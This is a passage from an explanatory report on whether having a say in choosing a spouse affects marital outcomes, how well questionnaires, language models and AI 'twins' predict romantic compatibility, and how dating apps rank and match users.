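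Adjusting for these differences is hard because the custom changed so fast. According to Child & Family Blog's *When the parental relationship is better, children do better (Nepal)* (2020), nobody in the Chitwan study who married between 1936 and 1945 had a say, while about half of those who married between 1986 and 1995 did. So among the oldest couples, researchers can't compare people who had a say with people who didn't.

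### When parents reject the choice

People who choose their own spouse sometimes do so against their parents' wishes, and the conflict could harm the marriage even if the choice was good. In *Marital Satisfaction in different types of Marriage*, Arif and Fatima (2015) separated choice from parental conflict by comparing three groups of 25 people in Lahore, Pakistan: people in arranged marriages, people who had chosen a spouse their parents accepted, and people who had chosen one their parents did not accept. They matched the groups on age, education, gender and income, and asked three questions about satisfaction, answered on a scale from 1 to 7.

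People whose parents had not accepted their choice averaged 5.80, compared with 6.50 for those whose parents had accepted it and 6.31 for those in arranged marriages. The difference between the last two groups was not statistically significant, but with 25 people in each group, the study was likely to detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more.

Arif and Fatima found their participants through acquaintances. They approached 40 people who had married without their parents' acceptance, and 15 of them refused or returned the questionnaire unfinished. Everyone they approached for the other groups took part. The true gap is larger than the one they measured if the unhappiest people dropped out, and smaller if the happiest did.

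Arif and Fatima say that Pakistani families mostly ask for young people's consent to an arranged marriage, so their arranged group may have included few people who had no say. That makes the study better evidence about parents' approval than about participation. Parents often give a couple money and emotional support, and a couple who marry against their parents' wishes may lose both and face criticism. *Semi-arranged marriages and dowry ambivalence* (Diamond-Smith and colleagues, 2020) discusses a related benefit of involving the families in the match, which is that a wife may get on better with her in-laws.

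### Women who had no say

Some researchers have looked for harm among women who did not choose their husbands. Andarge and Shiferaw (2018), in *Disparities in Intimate Partner Violence among Currently Married Women*, surveyed 696 women in Arba Minch, a town in southern Ethiopia, and 62% said their husband had been physically, sexually or psychologically violent at some point in the marriage. The odds of such violence were 1.75 times as high for women who had not chosen their husband, after adjustment for education, income, the husband's use of alcohol or the stimulant khat, and other factors. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.01 to 3.06, so the true odds could be almost the same for both groups or about three times as high for women who had not chosen.

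If 61% of the women who chose their husbands had experienced violence, an odds ratio of 1.75 would mean that about 73% of the women who did not choose theirs had experienced it. It does not mean that 75% more women experienced violence.

Only about 85 women had not chosen their husbands, and Andarge and Shiferaw grouped women whose parents or guardians arranged the match with women whose husbands had abducted them. A man who abducts a woman to marry her has already used force against her. If 20 of the 85 had married their abductors and all 20 reported violence, the share reporting violence among the remaining women would be about 65%, close to the 61% for women who chose their husbands. Andarge and Shiferaw do not say how many women were abducted, so their result cannot show that women are at greater risk when their parents choose.

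Poverty may also explain some of the difference. About 15% of women in households short of food had not chosen their husbands, compared with 7% in other households. Violence in the past year was also more common in households short of food, at 66% compared with 24%. Andarge and Shiferaw adjusted the result on lifetime violence for income but not for food shortages. They found no link between who arranged the marriage and violence in the past year.

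*Investigating the status of marital burnout and related factors in married women* (Nejatian, Alami and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 936 women at health centres in Gonabad, Iran. The 49 women who described their marriage as mandatory averaged 67.1 on a marital burnout scale that runs from 21 to 147 and covers exhaustion, hopelessness and feeling trapped. The other women averaged 54.8. The gap is large, about two-thirds of a standard deviation, though 49 women is a small group.

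Adjusting for other factors roughly halved the gap, to about 6 points. But one of those factors was the woman's satisfaction with her marriage. A woman may be dissatisfied because her family made her marry, so adjusting for satisfaction could hide part of the harm the researchers wanted to measure.

A woman who had no say in the match may also have less say once she is married. The Nepali research organisation CREHPA (2008) concluded this from limited evidence about young brides in South Asia who barely knew their husbands. It reported that they had less control over sex and other decisions in their new home. These women had also married early and had few people to turn to for help, so their lack of say over the match is only one possible cause.

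### Experiments on choosing and being chosen for

Surveys cannot easily show whether having a say causes any of these differences, because families decide who gets a say. Researchers can make that decision in an experiment, but only for choices much smaller than marriage.

Iyengar and Lepper (1999), in *Rethinking the Value of Choice*, gave word puzzles to about a hundred American children aged seven to nine. Some children picked the type of puzzle. Others got the same puzzles those children had picked but were told that the experimenter or their mother had made the choice, so the groups differed only in who they thought had chosen.

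Anglo American children were most motivated when they chose for themselves, and Asian American children when they believed their mothers had chosen. In her book *The Art of Choosing* (2010), Iyengar wrote that the Asian American children solved 30% more puzzles when they thought their mothers had chosen than when they chose for themselves. The Anglo American children solved two and a half times as many when they chose for themselves as when they thought their mothers had chosen. In a second study, Asian American children also responded well when their classmates chose.

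The general finding that choice motivates people is well supported. Patall, Cooper and Robinson (2008) combined 41 studies and found that having a choice usually increased motivation, more so in children than in adults. The finding about mothers has less support. Xue-hua Bao and Shui-fong Lam reported in 2008 that having a choice mattered less to Chinese children who felt close to the adult choosing for them, which suggests that trust matters as well as culture. Even so, a child working hard on a puzzle for a few minutes is in a very different situation from an adult living with a spouse.

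Adults may want control even when it costs them money. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) designed an experiment to measure how much they would pay for it. One participant could choose a project and how much effort to put into it, or let a partner with different interests decide both. The first participant could require a minimum effort from the partner, and had to name the lowest minimum at which they would hand over control. At that minimum, keeping control and giving it up should be equally attractive.

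Each of these options amounted to a gamble with known chances and payoffs. The researchers later asked the same people how much money each gamble was worth to them with no decision attached. Suppose someone who had earlier treated the two options as equal valued the gamble from handing over control at 120 and the gamble from keeping it at 100. That person had been giving up 20 to stay in charge. A large majority gave up something, and on average the gamble from handing over control was worth about a sixth more. A person can therefore expect better results from a delegate and still prefer to decide. The effect may be much larger or smaller when the decision is about a spouse.

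Choosing can also make people feel worse. In the United States, parents usually decide whether to withdraw life support from a critically ill newborn, whereas in France doctors traditionally decided unless the parents objected. *Tragic Choices* (2009), by Simona Botti, Kristina Orfali and Sheena Iyengar, used interviews with bereaved parents in both countries and found more guilt and doubt among the Americans. There were few interviews, and the countries differ in other ways, so the researchers also ran three experiments in which people imagined being the parent. Those who made the decision felt worse than those who read that doctors had made the same one, yet participants were still reluctant to give up the decision. Imagined grief may be a poor guide to real grief, but a woman who chose her own husband may similarly blame herself if the marriage is failing.

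In a 2002 study, Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert tested whether people are happier when they can change their minds. Students on a photography course printed two of their pictures and gave one away. Some could swap the prints over the next few days, while others had to make a final choice. The students who could swap liked their print less, although other students had predicted that the option to swap would make no difference. In a related experiment, most people wanted the option to change their minds.

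If this applies to marriage, some couples may be content partly because they cannot easily leave, regardless of who chose the match. *Socioeconomic benefits and limited parent–offspring disagreement in arranged marriages in Nepal* reports a national divorce rate below 1%, which makes the choice of a spouse effectively permanent there. But a small experiment with photographs is weak evidence about marriage, and a woman who cannot leave a violent husband is harmed far more than someone who cannot swap a print.

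In *Give Me a Choice*, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when AI restricts people's options. They asked 274 people to watch videos of a delivery drone and decide how to save it when something went wrong. Everyone saw six possible actions, but a simulated AI let some people select only four, two or one of them. The correct action was always available in the nine scored scenarios, so people with one option made more correct decisions than anyone else.

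People with one option also felt less in control. After the fifth scenario, they rated their autonomy at about 4.1 out of 7, compared with about 5.1 for people with two. They found the task less meaningful than people with two or six options did, but were no less motivated. Having four or six options instead of two made no significant difference to how autonomous people felt.

Participants had seven seconds to choose, and doing nothing counted as a failure, so people given only one option had no veto. The study was a single online experiment that took most people about 40 minutes, and its AI system never removed the right answer. A system that made mistakes could have reduced people's autonomy without improving their decisions.

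### Why people with a say might be happier

People who have a say in choosing their spouse might have better marriages because they turn down unsuitable partners, or because they feel more committed to someone they helped to choose. The difference could also be a selection effect, if they come from freer families whose children would have had better marriages anyway. Each explanation leads to different predictions.

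If having a say helps people because they can turn down bad matches, it should help most when they can learn about the other person first. Most Indian women who chose jointly with their parents met their husband only at the wedding or in the month before it. They could reject a man because of his job, or because a cousin said he drank, but they had little chance to see how he would treat them. Parents and children in Chitwan also look for much the same things in a spouse, so a daughter with a veto might often accept the man her parents would have chosen anyway. To test this explanation, researchers would need to know how many proposals each person refused, and the Chitwan question about who selected the spouse doesn't measure that.

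If commitment is the reason, having a say should help even when it does not change the match. Iyengar and Lepper's experiment is the best evidence for this, because the puzzles were the same whoever seemed to have chosen them. The Chitwan results may also fit this explanation slightly better than the idea that a say helps by letting people turn down unsuitable partners, which ought to improve communication as well as satisfaction. But people who helped choose a spouse may simply be less willing to tell an interviewer that they chose badly.

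Couples can also become committed without having had a say. *Why Would Such a Person Dream About Heaven?* (Bowman and Dollahite, 2013) studied Hindus in arranged marriages in Jaipur and concluded that the choices people make during a marriage matter more to their happiness than the choice of spouse. The study included only arranged marriages, so it could not test whether having a say would have made these couples happier.

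*How Love Emerges in Arranged Marriages* (Epstein, Pandit and Thakar, 2013) suggests that love marriages may look better in some cultures because the people who enter them are richer. If family background also explains why having a say matters, the difference should shrink when researchers adjust for background. In Chitwan, having a say was still one of the most important factors after Allendorf and Ghimire adjusted for schooling, caste and occupation, which counts against this explanation but does not rule it out. A father who asks his daughter about a suitor is probably also more likely to help her if the marriage goes wrong, and adjusting for schooling and caste does not account for that. Comparing sisters whose parents consulted one and not the other would remove much of this difference between families.

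The experiments show that choosing can change how people feel, and the surveys show that people with a say tend to be more satisfied. Nobody has shown how much of the difference between marriages comes from rejecting bad matches and how much comes from commitment to a choice. This matters for AI matchmakers because users need good information and a real chance to refuse if they benefit by rejecting bad matches, while feeling involved might be enough if the benefit comes only from commitment.

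### When a veto is weak

A person with a veto may still accept someone they would rather refuse. Suppose a woman gives a proposed husband a value of *v*, expects a future worth *w* if she refuses him, and would pay a cost of *c* for refusing. She accepts if

*v* > *w* − *c*

Suppose a woman rates a proposed husband at 5 out of 10 and expects the next proposal to be a 7. If she can refuse freely, she turns him down. If refusing would cause trouble at home that she counts as a loss of 3, waiting is worth only 4 to her, so she accepts. An interviewer who asked only whether she agreed would record the same answer for her as for a woman who was delighted with the match.

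Having few alternatives has the same effect, because it lowers what she can expect if she refuses. Some South Asian parents bring kidnapping cases against men who elope with their daughters, and several Indian states have banned marriages between people of different religions or require special registration for them. A woman who refuses her parents' candidate may therefore be realistically unable to marry the man she prefers, and can only wait for her parents to propose someone else. Waiting is riskier if she expects fewer proposals as she gets older.

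A second option could help, as it did in the drone experiment, where people with two options felt about as autonomous as people with six. But people can feel free to choose without having a good option. If parents present two unsuitable men, their daughter has little more power than if they had presented one.

A person with little time cannot find out how well a proposed partner suits them. Even among Indian women who chose their own husbands, nearly half had known them for less than a month before marrying. A deadline does less harm when saying yes commits a person to very little, as with Known's 24-hour limit for accepting a date.

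People may also accept a proposal because they trust whoever makes it. The Asian American children in Iyengar and Lepper's study worked hardest on puzzles they wrongly believed their mothers had picked. Trust saves effort when a parent knows more, but it can stop a person from looking for faults. An AI matchmaker could have a similar influence if it presented one person as the best match out of thousands.

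Outsiders can't easily tell whether a veto is real. If 100 young women in a district all accept the first man their parents propose, the parents may be excellent judges or the daughters may be afraid to refuse. Interviewers would learn more by asking each woman whether she had ever turned anyone down and, if so, what happened to her.

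## Whether a good match can be predicted before two people meet

Parents who propose a husband and companies that offer a single introduction both assume that someone can predict whether two strangers will suit each other. Psychologists have tested this mostly at speed-dating events, where each person spends a few minutes with about a dozen others and rates each of them. These ratings let researchers separate the compatibility of two people from how appealing each is to people in general and how choosy each is.

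### Appeal, choosiness and compatibility

Suppose three women each meet the same three men and rate, from 1 to 10, how much they would like to see them again.

| | Dan | Eli | Finn | Her average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Beth | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Carla | 9 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| His average | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Asha is choosy and Carla is easy to please. Dan is the most popular man and Finn the least. Someone who knew only each person's average would predict a rating by adding the woman's average to the man's and subtracting the overall average of 5. For Asha and Finn, this gives 3 + 4 − 5 = 2. Asha gave Finn a 4, so she likes him 2 points more than her choosiness and his popularity would suggest. Carla gave him a 5, but her predicted rating was 6, so she likes him less than expected.

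These leftover points reflect compatibility and some chance, such as a joke that happened to go down well. The men rate the women too, and a match needs liking on both sides. If Finn gave Asha an 8 when the men's averages predicted a 7, a good matchmaker would introduce them, even though Finn is the least popular man and Asha is the choosiest woman. A matchmaker who could predict only general appeal would send all three women to Dan.

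### What questionnaires predict

In *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?*, Joel, Eastwick and Finkel (2017) applied this split to 350 students who went to speed-dating events in 2005 and 2007. A week or two beforehand, the students spent half an hour answering questions about their personality, values, attractiveness and ideal partner, which produced 182 measures for the first group and 112 for the second. After each four-minute date, they rated how much they desired the other person.

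The researchers then used random forests, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of thousands of decision trees, each built from random parts of the data. The method can find combinations of traits that nobody thought to look for, such as extraverts appealing mainly to people with low self-esteem.

| Part of desire | Share of all differences in desire | How much of that part the questionnaires predicted |
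|---|---|---|
| Choosiness | 12–14% | up to 18% |
| General appeal | 23–26% | up to 27% |
| Desire for a particular person | 31–36% | almost none |

Chance and measurement error made up the rest. The questionnaires predicted roughly 8% of the differences in desire, nearly all of it by predicting how appealing or choosy people were. Most of the models predicted desire for a particular person slightly less accurately than guessing the same average for every pair would have.

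Joel and colleagues ran two checks on whether random forests can find compatibility. The method found patterns of compatibility that they had planted in made-up data. It also predicted 16–29% of desire for a particular person when given the impressions that students recorded after each date. The second check is weaker, because the best predictor was a feeling of chemistry, which is nearly the same as desire.

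Compatibility may depend on something the questionnaires didn't measure, or on many tiny effects that only a study of thousands of people could detect. It may also arise in the conversation itself, in which case no questionnaire could predict it.

The students were also similar in age and education. In a more varied group, age, class or religion might well predict who likes whom, and families and matrimonial websites usually check these first. A delegate might therefore still be able to rule out obvious mismatches, but the results are evidence against any claim to pick the most compatible of fifty suitable candidates from a form.

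Attraction after four minutes is also very different from a good marriage. The largest study of established couples, Joel, Eastwick, Allison and colleagues' (2020) *Machine learning uncovers the most robust self-report predictors of relationship quality*, combined 43 datasets from 29 laboratories, covering more than 11,000 couples. People's views of their own relationship, such as how committed their partner seemed and how appreciated they felt, predicted up to 45% of the differences in relationship quality at the start of a study and up to 18% at the end. Personal characteristics such as depression, life satisfaction and insecurity about relationships predicted up to 21% at the start and up to 12% at the end.

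A matchmaker can't use the stronger predictors, because nobody can say how appreciated they feel by someone they haven't met. Those predictors may also be weaker than they look. In *Predicting relationship quality with itself?* (2026), Kim, Joel and colleagues examined 34 common relationship measures and found that a single general factor captured most of the differences between people. Someone who is happy with their partner tends to give high answers to everything, so appreciation predicts satisfaction partly because both measure that general happiness.

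Personal characteristics can be measured before two people meet, but they mainly predict whether someone will be satisfied in a relationship, rather than which partner would satisfy them. Once the 2020 team knew how a person saw the relationship, neither partner's personal characteristics improved the prediction. These characteristics also barely predicted whether a relationship would get better or worse. All these couples had already chosen to be together, so the data contain none of the bad pairings a matchmaker would most want to avoid.

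### When people say what they want

Most matchmakers start by asking clients what they are looking for, and AI matchmakers such as Known and Bee do much the same. This works only if people like partners who fit the description they gave.

Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues (2024), in *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching*, tested this with 10,358 people in 43 countries. Participants rated how much they wanted each of 35 traits in a partner, and the researchers compared these ratings with the traits of each participant's partner or of someone else the participant knew.

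Simply comparing people's ideals with their partners' traits would exaggerate how much ideals matter. Nearly everyone wants a kind partner and is happier with one, so people with kind partners would seem to have found their own ideal when they had only found someone most people would like. The researchers therefore subtracted the average answer for each trait, leaving what was distinctive about each person's ideals and each partner.

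People whose partner matched their ideals one standard deviation better than average rated that partner 0.19 standard deviations more positively. The figure fell to 0.11 when the researchers also accounted for how well the partner matched what people generally want. For single traits, the average effect was 0.04. Results were similar for people who had reported their ideals before their relationship began, which makes it less likely that they had adjusted their ideals to fit their partner.

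These effects are real but small. If we treat the two larger ones as simple correlations, a matchmaker who picks whichever of two candidates better fits the client's ideals would choose the one the client prefers about 54 to 56 times out of 100, compared with 50 for a coin toss.

People were also wrong about which traits mattered to them. Both sexes, especially women, underestimated the importance of attractiveness. Women overestimated how much they cared about a partner's earning potential, while men underestimated it. A delegate that relied on a woman's stated preferences might therefore reject a handsome teacher she would have liked and propose a plain banker she wouldn't like. Parents who care about income themselves may be especially willing to take her stated preference for a high earner literally.

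Ignoring what people say they want would also be a mistake. A woman may be more attracted to the teacher and still have good reasons to want a husband with a steady income. Her ratings show what she likes, which is not always what she thinks would be good for her. Two people who disagree about having children have a problem however much they like each other. A sensible delegate might treat requirements about income or children as firm, and descriptions of an ideal personality as rough guesses that a few meetings could correct.

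### Language models and simulated dates

A language model can process conversations, not just questionnaires, so it might detect compatibility that a form misses. Matz, Peters and colleagues tested this in *Can Large Language Models Detect Verbal Indicators of Romantic Attraction?* (2024), using transcripts of 964 dates from the same 2007 events that Joel and colleagues had studied. They asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, how likely each pair was to exchange contact details, which 23% of pairs did.

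GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.12 with what happened, on a scale where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one. People who read the transcripts did about as well, at 0.13, while people who watched videos of the dates reached 0.31. Seeing faces and hearing voices probably helped. The comparison also favoured the viewers because the researchers averaged the opinions of at least 12 viewers but only four readers, and averaging more opinions cancels out more individual errors.

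GPT-4 and the human readers made some of the same mistakes, such as treating a cheerful tone as a sign of attraction when it had almost no connection with whether a pair exchanged details. Pairs who mentioned money were less likely to exchange details, but GPT-4's predictions didn't reflect this.

Before two people meet, a matchmaker has no transcript of their date, so some researchers have a language model play both people and then judge the simulated date. In *Love First, Know Later* (2025), Shang, Yan and Liu did this with data from speed dates at Columbia University. Given one pair that matched and one that did not, their simulation would rank the matched pair higher 60% of the time. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method that needs no simulation, would do so 61% of the time.

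Shang and colleagues also proved that if simulated people behaved more and more like the real ones, the resulting matches would approach the best possible stable set. The proof assumes that a few critical moments decide how a relationship turns out and that people respond to them consistently. It does not show how closely today's simulations match real behavior.

The second test used data on divorce. Simulated arguments and decisions scored 92% on the same ranking measure, but logistic regression scored 100%. A perfect score suggests that the questionnaire answers nearly revealed who had divorced. Respondents already knew how their marriages had gone, so the result is poor evidence that anyone can predict a divorce before the couple meet.

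Reported accuracy can also mislead when most dates don't lead to a match. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2025) built digital twins, or AI versions, of 551 Columbia speed daters and reported in *CogniPair* that the twins predicted matches with 77.8% accuracy. At the events Matz and colleagues studied, predicting "no match" every time would have been right 77% of the time. *CogniPair* emphasised the comparison with other language-model systems, the best of which reached 69.1%. Twenty people also watched recordings of their own twins on simulated dates and agreed with 74% of the twins' choices, though watching a twin make a choice may have made that choice seem more reasonable.

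Several members of the same team ran a much stricter test in November 2026. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of strangers who talked by video for at least 25 minutes and then rated how much they liked each other. The team built AI twins of 710 people from a few facts about each person, a personality questionnaire and excerpts from their other calls. The twins were put into 355 pairs. Each pair met four times, and each twin rated its partner.

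The twins' ratings had a correlation of 0.277 with how much the real people liked each other. The correlation was 0.242 for questionnaires alone and 0.330 for questionnaires combined with the ratings people had given and received in earlier calls. It was 0.321 when the same language model read the real conversation, so the simulated conversation contained most of what the model could find in the real one.

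The table compares these results by how often each method would rank the more successful of two pairs higher, where chance would give 50%. The figures from Matz and colleagues and from Ye and colleagues are approximate conversions from correlations.

| Method | Information used | Definition of success | Right pair first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Shang and colleagues | Answers before the date | Both wanted to meet again | 61% |
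| Simulated dates, Shang and colleagues | Answers before the date | Both wanted to meet again | 60% |
| Questionnaires and past ratings, Ye and colleagues | Answers and earlier calls | Liking after a video call | about 61% |
| Digital twins, Ye and colleagues | Answers and earlier calls | Liking after a video call | about 59% |
| GPT-4, Matz and colleagues | Transcript of the real date | Exchanged contact details | about 58% |
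| Human readers, Matz and colleagues | Transcript of the real date | Exchanged contact details | about 59% |
| Human viewers, Matz and colleagues | Video of the real date | Exchanged contact details | about 71% |

The twins' ratings carried some information that questionnaires and past ratings lacked, but it is unclear how much they improve a prediction. When Ye and colleagues trained a small statistical model on the twins' answers together with their owners' questionnaires and past ratings, the correlation rose from the earlier 0.330 to 0.378. This improvement was only just statistically significant, and more than a third of it came from weighting the past ratings better, which did not require the twins. The part that came from the twins' answers was small enough to be due to chance. Each person also appeared in only one test pair, so the study could not separate compatibility from general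 appeal the way speed dating can. Two charming people tend to like each other, and their twins may have rated each other highly for the same reason.

The twins predicted their owners' preferences poorly. When one person in a pair liked the other more, the twins correctly identified which one only 53–54% of the time. When given their owners' past ratings of people, they mostly copied the average. Training the twins to talk more like their owners made the predictions worse, partly because those twins kept repeating whole sentences. Ye and colleagues conclude that people should treat a twin's recommendation as a hint and check it by meeting.

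All these systems used models much weaker than the best available in late 2026. The data agreement required Ye and colleagues to run their model on their own computers, so they chose a fairly small open one. A stronger model might extract more information from the same conversations, but nobody has published a test of one on real couples.

Other simulations reproduce what men and women want on average. In *Three Essays on Dating and Marriage Using Deep Learning*, simulated men cared most about looks and simulated women gave more weight to intelligence, as in a real speed-dating experiment. *From Preference to Reciprocity* (2026) found that appearance mattered most to simulated men, and housing, income and education to simulated women. It checked the simulated choices against a statistical model of people's preferences rather than real couples. A simulation could reproduce these averages accurately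 and still fail to predict whether one particular person will like another.

### How belief can make a prediction look accurate

A prediction about two people can change how they treat each other. In 2014, the dating site OkCupid revealed that it had shown some users false match percentages. The percentages normally came from users' answers to questions about themselves and what they wanted. OkCupid told some pairs who scored 30% that they were a 90% match, and some pairs who scored 90% that they were a 30% match. It then counted how often a first message led to an exchange of at least four messages.

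| True score | Shown as 30% | Shown as 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | about 10% | about 17% |
| 90% | about 16% | about 20% |

Telling poorly matched users that they were a good match helped about as much as actually being a good match. Among pairs shown the same score, those with a higher true score still did better, so OkCupid's calculation had some value. But users could also read each other's profiles, and the score may partly have reflected things they could see there, such as age or politics. Exchanging four messages is also a very modest measure of success.

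Even random scores could look accurate if people believe them. Suppose a company randomly labels 500 pairs a 90% match and another 500 a 30% match, and people respond to the labels as OkCupid's poor matches did. About 85 pairs in the first group would have a conversation, compared with 50 in the second. The company could truthfully report that its high-scoring pairs were 70% more likely to talk, even though the scores were random. To find out whether a score predicts anything, a company has to hide it from some users or show them a false one.

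Believing in matching algorithms may also affect how a first date goes. Liesel Sharabi, a communication researcher who studies online dating, surveyed people before and after a first date with someone they had met online. Those who had more faith in the algorithms before the date tended to have better dates. The study was observational, however, and people who expect algorithms to work may be more optimistic about dates in general.

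The Marriage Pact, a matching event that began at Stanford University in 2017, shows why company figures are hard to interpret. Fortune (2024) reported that nearly half a million students had taken part, each receiving one name and a percentage rating the match. According to WNYC Studios' *Forget Dating Apps—the “Marriage Pact” Goes for the Long Haul*, the organisers say that almost 30% of matches meet in person, compared with 1–2% on dating apps. The algorithm may explain the difference, but students also have plenty of reason to meet a match when it is the only name they get all year and has a high score beside it.

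Human matchmakers can have the same effect. If a trusted aunt tells a couple they are perfect for each other, they may be more patient with an awkward first meeting, and she may take the result as proof of her judgement. Their patience helps if they discover they get on, but it may lead them to overlook warning signs.

### Relatives and AI as judges of what a person wants

A delegate who knows someone well might at least know what that person wants. Medical researchers have tested this more thoroughly than marriage researchers have. They ask patients whether they would want a treatment in an imagined situation, and ask the relative who would decide for them to guess the answer. In 2006, David Shalowitz and colleagues combined 16 such studies and found that relatives and other stand-ins guessed correctly 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them for the role, or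 when the two had discussed the patient's wishes.

An accuracy of 68% is not very impressive for a yes-or-no question. If 70% of patients would refuse a treatment, a stranger who always guessed "refuse" would do slightly better. Predicting a patient's choice is also easier than matchmaking in one important way, because a patient can state a wish about treatment in advance, whereas Asha has no opinion of Finn until she meets him.

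People's own answers also change, which limits how accurate any delegate can be. Ye and colleagues cite a study in which AI simulations based on two-hour interviews and surveys matched 72.8% of people's answers to a large social survey. Two weeks later, the people themselves gave the same answers only 79.5% of the time. Other AI simulations, or "twins", have done much worse. DAPLab's *Digital Twins* (2025) describes tests at Columbia University of more than 2,000 twins in 19 areas of life. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between twins' and people's answers averaged only about 0.20.

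Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) studied medical decisions in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*. They asked 15 people in Singapore to train an AI proxy running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The participants told it their preferences and considered whether they would want resuscitation in five situations, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life. They agreed with the proxy 86.7% of the time.

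That is higher than the 68% for relatives, but the two figures are not comparable because the participants had just explained their wishes to the proxy, while a relative may be guessing from a conversation years ago. Some of the situations were also easy to predict, since most people would want resuscitation after a treatable infection. A fair test would give a relative and an AI proxy the same information about the same patients, and compare both with a simple guess at what most patients want.

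Even so, six of the 15 participants could not name anyone they trusted to decide for them. If they lost the ability to choose, the decision might fall to a doctor or public guardian who had never met them. An AI proxy could help these people if it predicted their wishes better than a stranger would, even if it did worse than a devoted daughter.

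## How dating platforms choose whom to show

A dating platform's software can rank thousands of candidates, usually by predicting outcomes such as whether two people will each tap "like" on the other's profile. These outcomes are easier to predict than whether a couple would be happy together.

### From profile to ranked list

Rios, Saban and Zheng (2022), in *Improving Match Rates in Dating Markets Through Assortment Optimization*, studied a US dating app with about 800,000 active users. New members report their age, height, race, religion, education and location, and state what they want in a partner. The app considers a pair only if each person meets the other's requirements. From the people who remain, it picks three to nine profiles a day to show each user, 3.5 on average. At that average, someone who logs in every day sees about 1,300 people a year.

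The software also learns from what users do. *Reciprocal Recommendation System for Online Dating* (2015), based on data from a major Chinese site, describes two kinds of similarity. Two men have similar interests if they message the same women, and similar appeal if the same women message them. If Omar and Paul have messaged many of the same women, and Paul has also messaged Maya, the site may show Maya to Omar. This approach, called collaborative filtering, worked much better on the Chinese data than comparing profiles did. It works less well for new users because they have no messaging history.

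The next step is to estimate how likely both people are to say yes. *Integrating Predictive Models into Two-Sided Recommendations* (Sekiya, Otani and colleagues, 2026) explains how the Japanese app CoupLink does this. Men send most of the first likes on CoupLink, so the app estimates the chance that a man will look at his recommendations the next day, that he will like a particular woman, that she will log in within a week, and that she will like him back. It multiplies these four probabilities and shows him the women with the highest results. The models update daily, so today's likes and skips affect tomorrow's list.

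Given one profile that a man liked and one that a man skipped, CoupLink's model would give the liked profile the higher probability about 91% of the time. For women liking men back, the figure is 80%. Researchers who tried to predict how strangers' dates would go mostly scored about 60% on the same measure. But CoupLink's model can score well based only on how choosy each man is and how appealing each woman is to men in general, without detecting any compatibility. It also predicts a reaction to a profile, before the two people have spoken.

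### Why a favourite may rank low

A system that ranks candidates by the chance that both people will say yes is a reciprocal recommender. According to *Beyond Personalization* (2019), a system called RECON was the first to use this idea for online dating. In its simplest form, the score is

chance that she says yes × chance that he says yes in return

Suppose an app is choosing among three men for Maya.

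| Candidate | Chance that Maya says yes | Chance that he says yes in return | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Paul | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Raj | 30% | 50% | 15% |

Maya would like Omar most, but he ranks last because he would probably turn her down. Paul ranks first. If the app also accounts for Paul having only a 30% chance of logging in this week, compared with 90% for the other two, the scores become 13.5% for Raj, 7.2% for Omar and 6% for Paul. Raj, whom she likes least, now ranks first.

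This can save Maya from waiting for replies that never come. In a simulation with CoupLink's data, ranking women only by how much each man would like them led to 5.4 likes a day for the average woman, but only 0.04 mutual likes a day for the average man. Ranking by the full product reduced the likes to 3.7 a day but tripled the mutual likes. However, the app may be putting the most available men at the top, while Maya may assume they are the ones who would suit her best.

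### Stable matching in a group of six

After scoring every pair, a platform must still decide who should see whom, because many men may have the same woman at the top of their lists. In 1962, David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published a method for pairing members of two groups so that no two people would both prefer each other to the partners they got. Economists call such a set of pairs stable.

Suppose three men and three women rank each other, and all of them would rather have any partner than none.

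| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luis | Ana | Bea | Cleo |
| Max | Ana | Bea | Cleo |
| Noah | Bea | Ana | Cleo |
| Ana | Noah | Luis | Max |
| Bea | Luis | Max | Noah |
| Cleo | Noah | Luis | Max |

The men ask, and each woman provisionally keeps the best offer she has had so far:

1. Luis and Max ask Ana, and Noah asks Bea. Ana keeps Luis and turns Max down. Bea keeps Noah.
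2. Max asks Bea. She prefers him to Noah, so she lets Noah go.
3. Noah asks Ana. She prefers him to Luis, so she lets Luis go.
4. Luis asks Bea. She prefers him to Max, so she lets Max go.
5. Max asks Cleo, who has had no other offer and accepts.

Ana ends up with Noah, Bea with Luis, and Cleo with Max. Ana and Bea have their first choices, but Max and Cleo each have their last. The result is stable because everyone Max or Cleo would prefer is happier with their current match.

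A different arrangement could leave fewer people with their last choice. If Luis were with Ana, Max with Bea and Noah with Cleo, only Noah would be with his last choice. But Noah and Ana would rather be with each other, so this arrangement is not stable. Stability does not mean that people are happy with their partners or that their marriages will last. The method also needs everyone's rankings in advance, and people are poor at ranking strangers before they meet.

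When a group has several stable outcomes, the side that does the asking gets the one it likes best. This group has only one stable outcome, so the same couples would form if the women asked.

Online daters may get close to a stable outcome on their own. Hitsch, Hortaçsu and Ariely (2010), in *Matching and Sorting in Online Dating*, studied about 5,800 users of a dating site in Boston and San Diego who could browse and email freely. They estimated users' preferences from whom they emailed, then ran Gale and Shapley's method on rankings simulated from those preferences. The method appeared to give men partners 4.6% higher up their lists than the ones they had found themselves, and women partners 3.8% higher. But when the researchers tested their calculation on made-up data where no improvement was possible, it showed an even larger gain. They concluded that a central matchmaker would not have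 done noticeably better.

People did well in the simulation partly because they wanted different partners. If everyone had ranked the roughly 1,500 people of the other sex in the same order, the average user would have ended up with someone about 750 places below their first choice. Instead, men ended up about 36 places below theirs on average, and women about 28. But some of the variety in preferences came from random numbers that the researchers added to represent tastes they could not observe.

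### When everyone sees the same few people

Gale and Shapley's method gave each person one partner, but an app can recommend the same woman to thousands of men. In *Popularity Bias in Online Dating Platforms*, Celdir, Cho and Hwang (2024) found that a major South Korean platform was more likely to recommend users the more popular they were. Popular users then received more messages than they could handle, while unpopular users had less chance of finding anyone.

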